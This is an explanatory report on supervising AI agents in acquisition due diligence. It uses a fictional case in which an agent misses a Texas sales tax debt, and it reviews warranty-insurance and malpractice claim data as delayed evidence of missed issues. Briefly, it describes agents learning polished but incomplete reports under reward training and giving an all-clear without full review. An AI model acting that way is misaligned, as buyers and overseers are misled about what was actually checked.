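# Overseeing AI agents in due diligence when errors surface years later

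## How due diligence works and why its errors surface late

Due diligence is a buyer's investigation of a company before buying it. Lawyers, accountants and the buyer's own managers go through the company's records to find out what it owns, what it owes and what could go wrong under a new owner. They have to finish before closing, the day the purchase completes. Proof that they overlooked something may come years later, as a tax bill or a lawsuit, or may never come.

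AI agents now do part of the reading. An agent is an AI system that carries out the steps of a task, such as opening files and reporting findings, with limited human direction. The market for such systems is large. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) estimates that due diligence costs 1% to 4% of a deal's value, for a total of $50 billion to $200 billion a year. Pereyra writes for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, so the estimate deserves some caution.

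### What the reviewers look for

Lawyers handle the legal part of due diligence, accountants handle the financial part, and the buyer's business staff look at operations. *Due Diligence in Corporate Transactions* (Ciatto, Rubinstein and Suryavanshi, 2026), a manual for practitioners, has a long list of checks for the lawyers alone, including whether the sellers own the shares they are selling, whether the board approved the big decisions of the past, and which lenders hold claims on the machinery. Loan agreements and customer contracts get special attention because many contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party a right to object or leave when the company changes hands.

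The search starts with a request list. The seller responds by filling a data room, an online store of documents that the buyer's reviewers can open. The lawyers use a tracker to log what has arrived and who is reading it, and a lead lawyer divides the files among specialists in areas such as tax, employment and property. The seller's folders may not help much with this. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Room to Report* that folder names are an unreliable guide to legal relevance, and their LEXI system begins by sorting the files into 14 review areas, including taxes.

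At the end, the lawyers write a report. It should set out the unresolved risks, what to do about them, and the limits of the review, such as documents the seller never produced.

Human reviewers do not read everything with equal care either. *Legal Due Diligence* (Poxon, Prowse and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at the law firm Paul Hastings, calls the exhaustive review "rarely feasible or desirable" on current timetables. The lawyers say they increasingly write "red flag" reports that cover only material issues. When such a report doesn't mention an issue, it is hard to tell whether the reviewers checked and found nothing wrong, found a problem too small to mention, or never looked.

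### What the buyer does with the report

According to Ciatto and colleagues, buyers rarely walk away or go ahead with no changes. Usually the two sides rewrite the contract. Poxon and colleagues match the remedy to the problem. If the cost is certain and measurable, the buyer asks for a lower price. If the problem is real but its size or timing is unclear, the buyer asks for an indemnity, which is the seller's promise to pay if that particular problem causes a loss. A buyer who doubts that the seller will still have the money can ask for part of the price to be held in a separate account for a while. The seller can fix some problems, such as a missing licence, before closing.

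All of these deal with known problems. For unknown ones, the buyer relies on warranties. A warranty is a statement of fact about the company that the seller makes in the contract, for instance that the company has paid all its taxes. In American contracts the term is "representation and warranty". The seller lists exceptions in a schedule attached to the contract. If a warranty is false and the seller did not list the problem there, the buyer can claim damages.

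Many buyers now claim from an insurer instead of the seller. Warranty insurance (R&W insurance in America, W&I elsewhere) pays the buyer if a seller's warranty proves false. Allen Matkins' *Managing Representation & Warranty Insurance Claims* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that about two-thirds of mid-sized private deals use it. The buyer bears the first part of any loss, typically 0.5% to 1% of the deal's value. The policies exclude problems the deal team knew about at signing.

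That exclusion makes it harder to judge reviewers by their insurance record. Once a report names a problem, the buyer has to deal with it through the price or the contract, and the insurer should not have to pay for it. The claims data therefore include few of the problems that reviewers caught.

### What agents do in this work

*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal agents, distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by its planning, memory and use of tools. Planning breaks a job like due diligence into smaller goals. Memory carries facts from one stage to the next, and tools let the system search databases and open files. In the human-in-the-loop designs the survey describes, the human makes the final decision.

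In a sample task from Harvey, the agent receives background on a fictional $458 million acquisition, a data room, and a short instruction from a partner to find the change-of-control clauses, assess the risk to the deal and recommend next steps. Nobody tells it which files to open. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, is going further by building a tool with OpenAI to produce issue-by-issue reports in hours, subject to lawyers' oversight, according to Sugue's *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (2026).

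The weak point is coverage. One of the artificial data rooms that Pereyra describes holds more than 3,500 documents, about 45 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is far more than an agent can process at once, so it has to summarise as it goes, and summaries drop details. Pereyra adds that leading models tend to search by keyword and read selectively when the job requires going through all the documents, a habit that makes sense in programming, where the task is often to find the one relevant function. Law firms have traditionally handled the problem by having dozens of lawyers spend thousands of hours in total reading.

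Selective reading is riskiest when no single document contains the problem. A keyword search will probably find a clause that lets a big customer leave. A missing document is harder to notice because a search returns nothing for it. The hardest problems to find are those that appear only when a reader compares several documents that each look harmless.

### Four cases, two of which look the same

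Four cases matter when comparing a report with the facts. An issue found is a real problem that the report names. A missed issue is a liability that the available documents disclosed but the review failed to report. An undisclosed issue is a real problem that nothing in the data room indicated. A false alarm is a problem that the report names but that does not exist.

False alarms waste time and can sour a negotiation, but they tend to be exposed quickly because the seller has a strong incentive to show that the reviewer is wrong. Real issues that the reviewer finds go into the contract. Issues that the reviewer missed and issues that the seller didn't disclose both stay hidden until they cost the buyer money. Only the missed issues are the reviewer's errors, but both kinds look the same to the buyer when the loss arrives. To tell which kind it is, someone has to reread the data room as it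 stood before closing.

Even then, the line between disclosed and undisclosed is not always clear. If the seller provides tax permits for four states and the company sells in five, a competent tax reviewer would treat the gap itself as a disclosure, provided that some other document shows the sales in the fifth state.

In the ordinary case, the company is sound and the report rightly finds no problems. On the day of closing, nobody can tell that report from one that missed an issue.

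### A fictional purchase

Suppose a buyer pays $200 million for all the shares of Tolland, a fictional Ohio company that makes refrigeration controls and sells them to restaurants. The data room holds 4,000 documents. The buyer's law firm has an AI agent read them first and report anything likely to cost more than $500,000.

Tolland owes back sales tax in Texas. Until 2018, an American state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and states now set sales thresholds instead. Journal of Accountancy's *SALT implications of M&As* puts the Texas threshold at $500,000 and says many companies have come to owe tax in other states without knowing it. Tolland has sold $8 million of controls a year to Texas restaurants for four years, but it has no Texas permit, has filed no Texas returns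 and has never added the tax to an invoice. At a combined state and local rate of about 8%, it owes $640,000 a year, or $2.56 million by closing.

Three documents point to this. A spreadsheet in the finance folder breaks sales down by state. A list in the tax folder shows sales tax permits for Ohio and three neighbouring states. A sample invoice to a restaurant chain in San Antonio charges no tax. The agent searches for "sales tax", opens the tax folder, finds that Tolland filed its returns on time in all four states, and reports that sales tax compliance is in order. It opens the spreadsheet later, while checking revenue, and does not connect it with the permits.

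| Months from closing | What happens | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| −48 to −2 | Tolland sells into Texas without charging tax | Tolland's finance staff and outside accountants |
| −2 | The seller fills the data room | The seller's lawyers |
| −1.5 | The agent reports that sales tax is in order | The agent, by comparing the spreadsheet with the permit list |
| −1 | A tax associate checks the agent's report against the pages it cites | The associate, but only by opening files that the report does not cite |
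| −1 | The insurer's underwriter reads the report | The underwriter, with less time and the same report |
| 0 | Closing | |
| +3 | The buyer's staff update Tolland's tax registrations | The staff, when they ask where Tolland sells |
| +19 | Texas opens an audit | The state's auditor, and now the buyer |
| +26 | Texas assesses $4.9 million | Everyone |
| +28 | The insurer goes back to the data room | The insurer, who finds the spreadsheet |

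The debt stays with Tolland because the buyer bought its shares, and in a share purchase the company generally keeps its liabilities, "whether known or unknown", as Deloitte (2024) puts it in a guide to inherited tax debts. Tolland sells to customers in Texas for another 26 months under its new owner, which adds $1.39 million of tax, and penalties and interest bring the total to $4.9 million. A correct report would have prevented the debt from those 26 months, since Tolland could have started charging its customers the tax. For the debt from before the purchase, the buyer could have asked for a lower price, or for the seller to approach Texas voluntarily before closing, which Deloitte notes can reduce penalties and the number of years a state looks back.

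The agent's mistake did not determine the 26-month delay. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *The Auditing Process* lists the ways the state picks businesses to audit. Some start from the tax a business reports, and Tolland reports none, so the state would have to find it through other routes, such as information from other agencies or a tip from the public. A change of owner can also draw attention. According to Journal of Accountancy, audits after closing are common, especially when state systems flag the change.

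The audit could just as easily have come in year seven. According to Deloitte, the federal government generally has three years from filing to assess income tax, or six if the company badly understated its income. If a company filed no return, there is generally no time limit, and Section 111.205 of the Texas Tax Code allows the state to assess the tax "at any time". The passage of time therefore never proves that the review was sound, because the error may never surface if Texas never audits the company.

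The buyer still has time to claim on its insurance, since policies typically allow six years to give notice of tax matters, but it bears the first $1 million to $2 million itself. Allen Matkins expects the insurer to begin by asking whether the buyer knew, or should have known, about the problem, and to search the data room and the reviewers' memos for any reference to it. McGuireWoods, a law firm that acts for policyholders, says most policies exclude a loss only if the buyer had actual knowledge of an actual breach, so a red flag that somebody noticed but did not investigate is not enough. It also warns that insurers resist covering losses that accumulate after closing, which here would put the $1.39 million in dispute.

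As a by-product, this argument produces the second reading of the data room that can show whether an issue was missed or never disclosed. But the insurer wants to know what the buyer knew, and the parties can settle the claim without deciding whether the agent should have caught the problem. Texas would have sent the same bill in the same month even if the seller had left the spreadsheet and the invoice out of the data room, in which case the agent would have made no error.

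### Training on rewards, and two kinds of delay

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to spell out how to do the task well, but the scores have to be right. If polished reports score highly whether or not they are complete, the model will learn to write reports that are polished but not necessarily complete.

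Scoring an attempt requires ground truth, which is the answer that the scorer treats as correct. In the artificial data rooms that Pereyra describes, the builders planted the issues, so they can check an agent's report against a list of them. No such list existed for Tolland at closing. The law firm had an associate's approval of the report, an informed opinion that turned out to be wrong.

Oversight of AI systems mostly relies on quick feedback. A programmer runs the tests and learns within minutes whether an agent's code works, or a customer complains and the company fixes the fault that week. Pereyra expects due diligence agents to improve in a similar way, from the criticism of experienced lawyers, as junior associates do. This seems right for anything written in the report. The associate could have corrected a misread clause on the spot, but had no way to see that a paragraph about Texas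 was missing without repeating the search.

The term "delayed reward" covers two kinds of delay. Step delay is the number of actions between a decision and its reward within one task. Say the agent takes 5,000 actions over nine hours and leaves the tax folder at action 1,200. If a score comes only when the report is finished, the step delay is 3,800 actions, and the difficulty is working out which of the 5,000 actions caused a low score. Calendar delay is the time between finishing a task and learning its outcome, here about 27 months from the agent's report to the assessment.

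A test with planted issues has the full step delay but almost no calendar delay, because its builders can score the report the same afternoon. The real purchase has both delays, and a better method of dividing blame among 5,000 actions can't help until there is a score. By the time Texas sends its bill, the law firm will probably have replaced the model. If the firm used the old model on ten deals a month in the meantime, about 270 other buyers will have relied on an agent that tends to make the same mistake of leaving the tax folder too early.

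The law firm therefore faces three practical questions. How can it measure how much an agent misses when most of the misses have not surfaced and some never will? What can it train the agent on if the real results arrive only after the model has been retired? And how should it supervise the work before the outcome is known, so that someone compares the spreadsheet with the permit list while the buyer can still change the price?

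## Insurance claims after acquisitions: when hidden problems appear

A buyer that suspects a false warranty has to notify its insurer. The notice is dated, so it is easy to measure the reporting delay, the time from closing to the notice. Aon and Marsh, two of the insurance brokers that arrange these policies and help clients claim on them, publish yearly counts. Their figures give a fair idea of how long hidden problems take to surface, but are much less useful for judging whether a reviewer should have found them.

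### The timing of notices

Only about 18% of North American policies placed between 2019 and 2023 produced at least one notice, according to Aon's *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026). Aon's timing figures cover North American policies from 2012 to 2022 whose general cover has expired. General cover applies to ordinary warranties, such as those about contracts and accounts, and lasts three years, according to Aon's *2025 Transaction Solutions Global Claims Study* (2025). Buyers sent 49% of the notices on these policies within 12 months of closing, 27% in the second year and 24% after more than 24 months.

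The restriction to expired policies matters a good deal. A policy sold last year can't have produced a third-year notice yet, so including it would make problems seem to surface sooner than they do. Suppose a broker sells 1,000 policies a year, each year's policies eventually produce 200 notices, and the notices follow Aon's pattern over three years. The policies that are now exactly one, two and three years old will have produced 98, 152 and 200 notices. Of those 450 notices, 294 (65%) came in a policy's first year, but the true share is 49%.

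This effect may explain part of a trend that the insurer Liberty GTS reported. According to youTalk-insurance's *With notifications up 40% Liberty opens the door on M&A claims*, buyers notified 52% of large claims within 12 months on policies written in 2018 to 2020, against 41% on policies from 2015 to 2017. Liberty took this as a sign of faster discovery, but many of the newer policies were still open when it counted, so their later claims were missing. Marsh's *Transactional risk insurance claims trends*, which covers Asia, has a similar problem. It states that most claims surface within two years, but the figure it gives as support is for policies issued in 2023 and 2024, none of which was more than three years old.

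Even Aon's set is not quite complete, because buyers with policies from 2020 to 2022 can still report tax problems under their six-year tax cover. The share of notices after 24 months will probably rise slightly.

### What surfaces late

Notices sent more than 12 months after closing most often concern compliance with laws (23%), tax (21%) and financial statements (13%). Aon attributes most late notices to claims by third parties, such as auditors, consumers and employees, whose timing the buyer doesn't control. Tolland fits this pattern, since its buyer would notify the insurer in month 19, when Texas opened the audit.

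It would be easy to conclude that late problems are a different species from early ones. The shares do not differ that much:

| Warranty breached | All notices | Notices after 12 months | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Tax | 17% | 21% | less than 11% |
| Financial statements | 13% | 13% | 38% |
| Material contracts | 13% | 13% or less | 21% |

The figures are all Aon's, but they cover different years. The first column comes from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 highlights, both for policies placed since 2019. The middle column covers 2012 to 2025 and includes policies that are still open. With that caveat, tax and legal compliance rise by a few points after the first year, and the same three subjects also lead the list of early notices. Who discovers the problem changes more. The buyer's staff can find an accounting error once they run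 the company's books. Lowenstein Sandler's *Are Buyers Still Getting Paid?* (2023), a law firm's survey of 154 people in the market, reports that claims about financial statements usually follow shortly after closing.

The delay also varies by industry. In construction and infrastructure, buyers submitted 60% of their claims after the first year. Litigation and tax account for only about a third of those late claims, so audits and lawsuits do not fully explain the delay.

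Tax notices are common but rarely lead to large payments. Aon traces most tax notices in the technology sector to sales and use tax audits, which often end with no assessment or a small adjustment. Clyde & Co's *W&I Insurance in Germany* (2026) adds that European buyers often notify insurers of tax matters as a precaution when an audit or official enquiry begins. A tax notice is therefore weak evidence that the review missed anything, and Tolland's $4.9 million bill is worse than the usual outcome.

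### Marsh's figures, and how to read both brokers

Marsh counts the notices it received during a calendar year, whatever the age of the policy. *Marsh Report Highlights Rising Transactional Risk Claims Activity in 2025* (2026) reports 665 notices on 386 deals worldwide in 2025. Buyers sent 42% of their notices within a year of the policy's start, 59% within 18 months and 9% after more than 36 months. These shares are not comparable with Aon's, because they include open policies and because a busy year for deals adds many new policies. General cover has usually ended by month 36, so the 9% would be low however many problems surfaced after that.

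Marsh found that in 2025, for the first time, most of the amount paid came from claims that buyers had reported more than a year after closing. Recamara, in *W&I claims hit $650 million as financial statement breaches drive severity surge*, places this result under North America, where Marsh's clients received more than $412 million. Claims Journal reports it without naming a region, in an article that mixes North American and worldwide figures. The 9% fall in claims and the total of 289 notices are North American, while the share of payments above $20 million, about 43% of the total, is worldwide. Marsh's worldwide claim count rose by 34%, so a reader who took the 289 notices for the global total would get both the size and the direction of the change wrong.

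Insurers are also slow to pay. In Lowenstein Sandler's survey, 51% of respondents said that insurers took one to three years to pay after receiving a claim. The money that Marsh's clients received in 2025 therefore reflects deals from several years earlier more than recent reviews.

Both brokers have a commercial reason to stress late claims. Without insurance, a buyer would typically recover its losses from an escrow account containing part of the purchase price, often 10% to 15% according to Hunton, a law firm. These accounts usually last about a year, so examples of claims made in month 20 help brokers sell policies. Aon presents its timing figures as "a key differentiator" between insurance and escrow.

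This interest probably affects the emphasis more than the counts. Aon announces that more than half of notices now come after 12 months, but that share rose only two percentage points from 49% in the previous edition. Tokio Marine HCC (2025), an insurer with no obvious reason to emphasize late claims, also reports a marked increase in those that arrive more than two years into the policy. Europe seems to be moving the other way. Clyde & Co says notices there are arriving earlier than before, with about half in the first year and 78% within 24 months. Outsiders can do little to check these figures because, as the law firm Stewarts points out, most disputes settle before proceedings or go to arbitration, which leaves few public decisions.

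### When deals reviewed by agents will mature

Every deal in Aon's timing curve dates from 2022 or earlier, before today's agents existed, so the curve contains no evidence about them. A law firm can still use it to estimate roughly how long to wait for evidence about an agent.

Take a group of deals that close on 1 July 2026, with three years of general cover and six years of tax cover. If the old pattern holds, the evidence will arrive roughly as follows:

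| Date | What the buyers' claims will show by then |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | About 49% of the notices |
| July 2028 | About 76% of the notices |
| July 2029 | Nearly all notices under general cover, which ends |
| July 2032 | The last tax notices, as tax cover ends |
| 2033 to 2035 | Payment of the last tax claims, if insurers still take one to three years |

For the last deals of 2026, general cover ends in December 2029 and tax cover in December 2032. Aon first included policies from 2022 in its timing curve in its June 2026 study, so it should add those from 2026 in the summer of 2030. A later section describes methods for estimating the unreported claims before then.

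Aon breaks its claims down by type of breach, industry, deal size and type of buyer, but not by how the buyer's advisers did the review. Somebody would have to start recording that now for the 2030 edition to include a comparison of agents with human reviewers, which might make the wait worthwhile.

A single law firm would also have very few claims to learn from. The firm in the Tolland example handles ten deals a month, or 120 a year. If two-thirds of the buyers take out insurance, there will be 80 policies, and at Aon's rate about 14 will lead to a notice. Aon's 2025 study found that insurers had paid 19% of claims so far. At that rate, a year of deals would produce about three paid claims. That is too few to tell whether one agent is better than another, particularly when some may concern facts the seller concealed.

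### How well a claim measures a missed issue

The policies exclude problems that the deal team knew about, so a valid claim means that the warranty was false and nobody on the team knew. A paid claim is therefore better evidence of a hidden problem than a complaint from a disappointed buyer.

The inference is not certain, because insurers rarely use the exclusion. In Lowenstein Sandler's survey, 13% of the respondents who described why insurers had denied claims mentioned a team member's actual knowledge, down from 39% in 2020. The firm suggests that insurers use the exclusion less because such knowledge is hard to prove. Insurers may therefore pay some claims for problems that a reviewer noticed.

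The bigger difficulty is that a claim may concern an undisclosed issue, which no reviewer could have found. Aon's *Claim Frequency and Breach Trends* reports that payments over material contracts mostly follow the loss of a major customer, or a large drop in its business, when the seller did not disclose signs of this that existed before closing. The 2025 study mentions large retailers that refuse to speak to a potential buyer before the deal closes. If the warning was a phone call to the seller's head of sales, a reviewer would not have found it in the data room.

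The opposite error, a missed issue that never becomes a paid claim, has several causes. One is that policies commonly exclude matters listed in the seller's schedule of exceptions to the warranties, according to Allen Matkins. Suppose the seller of Tolland had listed the missing Texas permit in that schedule and the agent had overlooked the entry. The buyer would have no claim, even though the agent had clearly missed a problem stated outright on a single page.

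Small losses mostly drop out as well, because they fall within the retention, the first part of any loss, which the buyer bears. In the 2025 study, 54% of claims had either settled within the retention or gone dormant, 23% were still active and insurers had denied 4%. The 54% includes both real defects that cost little and audits that came to nothing. An earlier Aon count, reported by InsuranceNewsNet, gives a figure for settlements alone, with 39% of more than 950 North American claims through 2023 settled within the retention. Claims over wages and working hours, for example, have historically made up almost 10% of compliance claims, but only 1% of the money that insurers have paid for compliance breaches on policies since 2019. An agent could therefore be consistently bad at checking overtime records and hardly affect the payment figures.

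Counting notices instead of payments captures some of these cases. Clifford Chance (2025) advises buyers that they may have to notify the insurer even when the loss is below the retention, partly because one breach often leads to the discovery of others. However, a count of notices also includes all the precautionary notices about tax.

The retention can also skew a count of paid claims slightly towards late ones. Marsh's *Transactional risk insurance map* (2026) describes retentions that start at 0.5% of the deal's value and fall to 0.4% on the first anniversary of closing. On a $200 million purchase, the retention would fall from $1 million to $800,000. The buyer would receive nothing for a covered loss of $900,000 in month 11, but $100,000 for the same loss in month 13.

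Finally, the policy expires. If Texas had audited Tolland in year seven, the buyer could not have claimed, and Aon's records would show no claim on the deal.

The deals of 2021 offer a rough test of whether the quality of due diligence affects claims. Prices were high that year and buyers were in a hurry. In Canadian Lawyer's *Is a hotly competitive M&A market driving up insurance claims?*, Liberty GTS's president, Rowan Bamford, said the company's claims experience suggested that people had done due diligence "perhaps less rigorously". The industry expected a wave of claims on the 2021 policies. But Aon's clients gave notice of claims on only 16.3% of their policies from that year, and the insurers Aon surveyed reported 15%, the lowest figure for any year in that survey.

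The hurried reviews may have been good enough, or the damage may still appear in the size of the payments, since a third of the 2021 claims were still active when Aon wrote. But if a year of rushed work did not visibly change the frequency of claims, claim frequency is unlikely to reveal a modest difference between two agents.

Claim files would be more useful if insurers recorded whether the data room had disclosed the problem, but insurers and buyers mostly dispute other things. In Lowenstein Sandler's survey, insurers' usual grounds for refusing to pay were the size of the loss (47%) and whether a breach had occurred (40%). A buyer who thinks its lawyers should have connected the spreadsheet with the permit list has to bring a malpractice claim against them.

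## Legal malpractice records: which reviewers' errors become claims

Malpractice claims are much more relevant to evaluating a reviewer than warranty claims, because they allege that the lawyer did bad work rather than that the seller made a false statement. Insurers and regulators in North America have collected figures on malpractice claims since the 1980s, but few of those claims seem to involve due diligence, and most errors probably never become claims.

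### From an error to a payment

A lawyer's error ends in a payment only after five steps: it harms the client, the client discovers the harm, traces it to the lawyer and makes a claim before the legal deadline, and somebody pays. Some errors drop out at each step. If, hypothetically, six in ten got through each one, only about 8 in 100 would end in a payment.

Some errors do no harm. If Texas never audits Tolland, the buyer loses nothing and has nothing to claim. Lawyers can also correct some errors in time, as Levin explains in *When Lawyers Screw Up* (2019), a review of the book of the same title by Herbert Kritzer and Neil Vidmar. Their insurer hears about the problem, someone fixes it, and the insurer closes the file without paying. Warranty insurance also reduces the harm, because it can leave the buyer with only the retention to pay.

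Errors are more likely to be discovered in some kinds of legal work than in others. When a client dies, the family reads the will, and relatives who expected more have a reason to look for a drafting error. According to Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *ABA Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims Study 2020-2023*, about 14% of all reported claims involve wills, trusts and estates. Errors can still appear in the records after a long delay if some event makes people go back to the document. In due diligence, nobody has to reread the data room unless there is a dispute.

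To trace the loss to the lawyer, the buyer of Tolland would have to show that a competent reviewer would have compared the spreadsheet with the permit list, and it would probably need an expert witness to do so. A missed issue is not always malpractice, because the law requires reasonable care and a careful lawyer can still overlook something in 4,000 documents.

The buyer also has to show that the error caused the loss. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court required a client suing over a transaction to prove that it would have done better without the lawyer's mistake. For the $2.56 million of tax that Tolland owed at closing, the buyer must therefore prove that the seller would have cut the price or paid the tax. Causation is easier to prove for the $1.39 million that built up afterwards, since a correct report would have prevented it.

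Even a client with a good case may not make a formal claim. The experienced malpractice lawyers Kritzer and Vidmar interviewed would not take a case below a certain value, which ranged from $100,000 to $5 million depending on the lawyer. Levin points out that a large corporate client can instead threaten to take its business elsewhere unless the firm makes up for the error, and that lawyers and clients sometimes settle matters without telling the insurer. A buyer of $200 million companies could probably get its law firm to write off a large bill, and the write-off would not appear in any dataset.

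### When the time to sue begins

A limitation period is the time the law allows for starting a lawsuit. For errors that surface late, it matters a great deal whether the period starts when the lawyer acted or when the client discovered the error.

Section 214(6) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules gives clients three years from the malpractice to sue, whether or not they know about it, although the courts extend the time while the lawyer still represents the client in the same matter. In *McCoy v. Feinman* (2002), a divorce lawyer had negotiated a settlement in 1987 that left out a pension benefit payable if the husband died before retiring. The husband died in 1994, and the client found out and sued in 1996. New York's highest court held that the claim was years too late.

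California combines the two approaches. Section 340.6 of its Code of Civil Procedure gives the client one year to sue from when it discovered the facts, or should have discovered them with reasonable diligence, with an outer limit of four years from the error. Neither period runs while the client has suffered no actual injury, or while the lawyer still represents it in the matter.

The table applies both rules to Tolland, assuming that the law firm's work on the purchase ended at closing:

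| What happens | Last month to sue in New York | Last month to sue in California |
|---|---|---|
| Audit opens in month 19, insurer finds the spreadsheet in month 28 | 36 | Between 31 and 40 |
| Audit opens in month 40, bill arrives in month 47 | 36 (already past) | 48 |
| Audit opens in year seven | 36 (already past) | 48 (already past) |

In the first row, the California deadline depends on whether the buyer should have rechecked the data room when the audit began. If so, the buyer has less time than in New York, even though California's rule seems more generous. In the other rows, the buyer could argue that it was not injured until Texas sent the bill. The law firm would answer that the injury happened at closing, when the buyer paid full price for a company with a $2.56 million debt, and the firm probably has the better argument.

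Between months 36 and 72, a buyer with a New York law firm could still claim under its six-year tax cover but could no longer sue its lawyers. New malpractice claims from such a deal would therefore stop after three years, and anyone counting them might take the count as complete even though Texas could still send a tax bill.

### Claims against smaller firms

Missouri requires insurers to report every malpractice claim they close. The Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *Legal Malpractice Report* (2023) counts 1,377 closed claims from 2014 to 2023. Insurers paid on 455 of them (33%), an average of $164,478 each. Inadequate investigation was the main alleged error in 101 claims, and insurers paid on 42 of those, a somewhat higher rate than for all claims.

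Those 101 claims come from every kind of legal work, not just due diligence, so they could include one against a personal injury lawyer who never interviewed a witness. Only 102 of Missouri's claims involved corporate or commercial work. If poor investigation accounts for the same share of those as it does elsewhere, the state had seven or eight such claims in ten years, and some of them would not involve buying a company. Tax work produced nine claims and one payment.

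The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes a larger study every few years, based on figures that insurers volunteer. For the 2016 to 2019 edition, according to Legal News, the data came from 19 insurers, three of them Canadian. The latest edition covers 2020 to 2023, and Attorney at Law Magazine's *The Risky Business of Transactions, Deals and Transfers of Wealth* reports that 82% of its claims ended without a payment. Other counts give quite different figures:

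| Record | Period | Closed without payment to the client |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 2008–2011 | 72% |
| ABA | 2012–2015 | 62% |
| ABA | 2020–2023 | 82% |
| Missouri | 2014–2023 | 67% |
| Ontario | 2025 | about 89% |

The two earlier ABA figures come from the ABA Journal's *ABA study suggests legal malpractice insurers are settling sooner*, and the Ontario figure comes from LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in the province. The ABA figures do not form a trend. Baker and Swedloff (2015), in *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability*, point out that different insurers contribute to each edition of the ABA study, and each insurer fits its records into the ABA's categories as best it can.

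The types of error are more stable. In the six ABA editions that Baker and Swedloff compare, inadequate discovery or investigation accounts for 6% to 10% of claims, and in Missouri it accounts for 7%. Failure to anticipate a tax problem always accounts for less than 2% of claims.

Baker and Swedloff also found that 64% to 70% of claims cost the insurer less than $1,000 in expenses. They suspect that lawyers report almost anything that might become a claim, because they can lose their cover if they report late. A claim alone is therefore weak evidence of an error.

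The contents page of the 2008 to 2011 edition of the ABA's *Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims* lists two tables that measure delay, one covering the time from the error to the closing of the file and the other the time from the opening of the file to its closing. An analyst who had the averages for both could subtract the second from the first to estimate the average reporting delay. This would not give the spread of delays, which matters more here because the average could be two years even if a small group of errors took six years to be reported.

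In the 2012 to 2015 edition, the share of claims closed within six months of the error rose. The insurance specialists quoted in *Changes in Legal Malpractice Claims Profile Reflects a Stabilizing Economy* (Fyman, 2016) attribute the rise to how insurers handled claims rather than to faster discovery of errors. Insurers had fewer claims to process and were more willing to pay small sums to avoid the cost of a defence. Missouri's figures don't show how long errors took to surface, because its report does not give the dates of the errors. An earlier edition notes only that closed claims may come from incidents in any previous period.

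### Claims against large firms

Big acquisitions mostly go to big law firms, which are scarce in the ABA and Missouri data. The best public source on them is Baker and Swedloff's analysis of annual reports from the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), a mutual insurer for firms with at least 35 lawyers. For 1983 to 2013, the main figures are:

| Type of work | Share of claims | Share of losses | Average loss per claim |
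|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | 39% | 16% | $165,300 |
| Corporate | 26% | 41% | $634,900 |
| Securities | 4% | 13% | $1,432,600 |
| Banking | 2% | 5% | $1,124,400 |

Litigation brings the most claims, but transactional work accounts for most of the losses. This does not show that transactional lawyers make more mistakes, or worse ones. ALAS does not publish how many lawyers work in each area, so nobody can calculate a claim rate for corporate lawyers. The amounts at stake are also larger in transactional work, so a missed clause in a $458 million purchase can lead to a far larger loss than an equally careless missed deadline in a small lawsuit.

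The losses exclude the retention, the part of each claim that a law firm pays itself, which averaged $1.4 million in 2013. If the buyer of Tolland recovered most of its loss from the warranty insurer and settled with its lawyers for $1.2 million, an ALAS member with the average retention would pay the whole settlement, and ALAS's share of the losses would not change.

The membership also has a serious gap. For many years ALAS did not admit firms based in New York City, and in 2013 it still had no truly large firm from there. Large New York firms handle many of the country's biggest acquisitions. They arrange their own insurance, and very little about it is public.

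Gallagher's *What the Claims Data Actually Says* (2026), a leaflet from an insurance broker, calls litigation the most severe category as well as the most frequent, contrary to Baker and Swedloff. It gives no figures, and both ALAS's losses and more recent survey results suggest otherwise. Its one directly relevant statement is that claims over acquisitions "often arise from inadequate due diligence". This is plausible, but the ABA, Missouri and ALAS figures can't be used to check it because they have no category for due diligence.

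Kritzer and Vidmar compared how often different groups of lawyers report claims. According to Levin, the annual rate is about 0.75 per 100 lawyers at large firms, 3.75 at firms of up to five lawyers, and 12 in Oregon, where private practitioners have to buy insurance. Oregon's lawyers probably don't make 16 times as many mistakes as those at large firms. Some of the gap arises because ALAS leaves out claims it initially considers meritless. Large firms also put several lawyers on each matter, which lowers the rate per lawyer. Comparing agents across firms would be difficult for the same reason, because a firm whose insurer requires early reports would seem to have a worse agent.

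Mistakes account for few of the largest cases. Attorney at Law Magazine summarises a 2025 list from Lockton, another broker, of 83 publicly reported settlements and verdicts above $20 million since the mid-1980s. Lockton attributes only nine to mistakes alone, compared with 39 to dishonest clients and 13 to conflicts of interest. Three more combine a mistake with one of those other causes. In a typical dishonest-client case, the people the client cheated sue the law firm that helped with the paperwork. Such cases concern the firm's choice of client and give almost no evidence of how well it read documents.

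Mistakes cause a larger share of smaller claims. In an earlier analysis that Baker and Swedloff reproduce, Douglas Richmond, who helped compile the Lockton list, attributed 33 of 67 cases between $3 million and $20 million to mistakes. His explanation is that some of these cases come from small firms, which have fewer colleagues to catch an error, and that dishonesty and divided loyalty make settlements more expensive, while ordinary carelessness does not. Most missed liabilities in mid-sized deals would fall in this range or below it, so the famous cases are a poor guide to them.

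### The AI-related claims of 2026

Insurers have only recently begun to report malpractice claims involving AI. In the broker EPIC's 2026 survey of 13 insurers, which together cover more than 80% of America's 200 largest law firms by revenue, seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who runs the survey, said that in earlier years insurers had worried about AI but had not seen any claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

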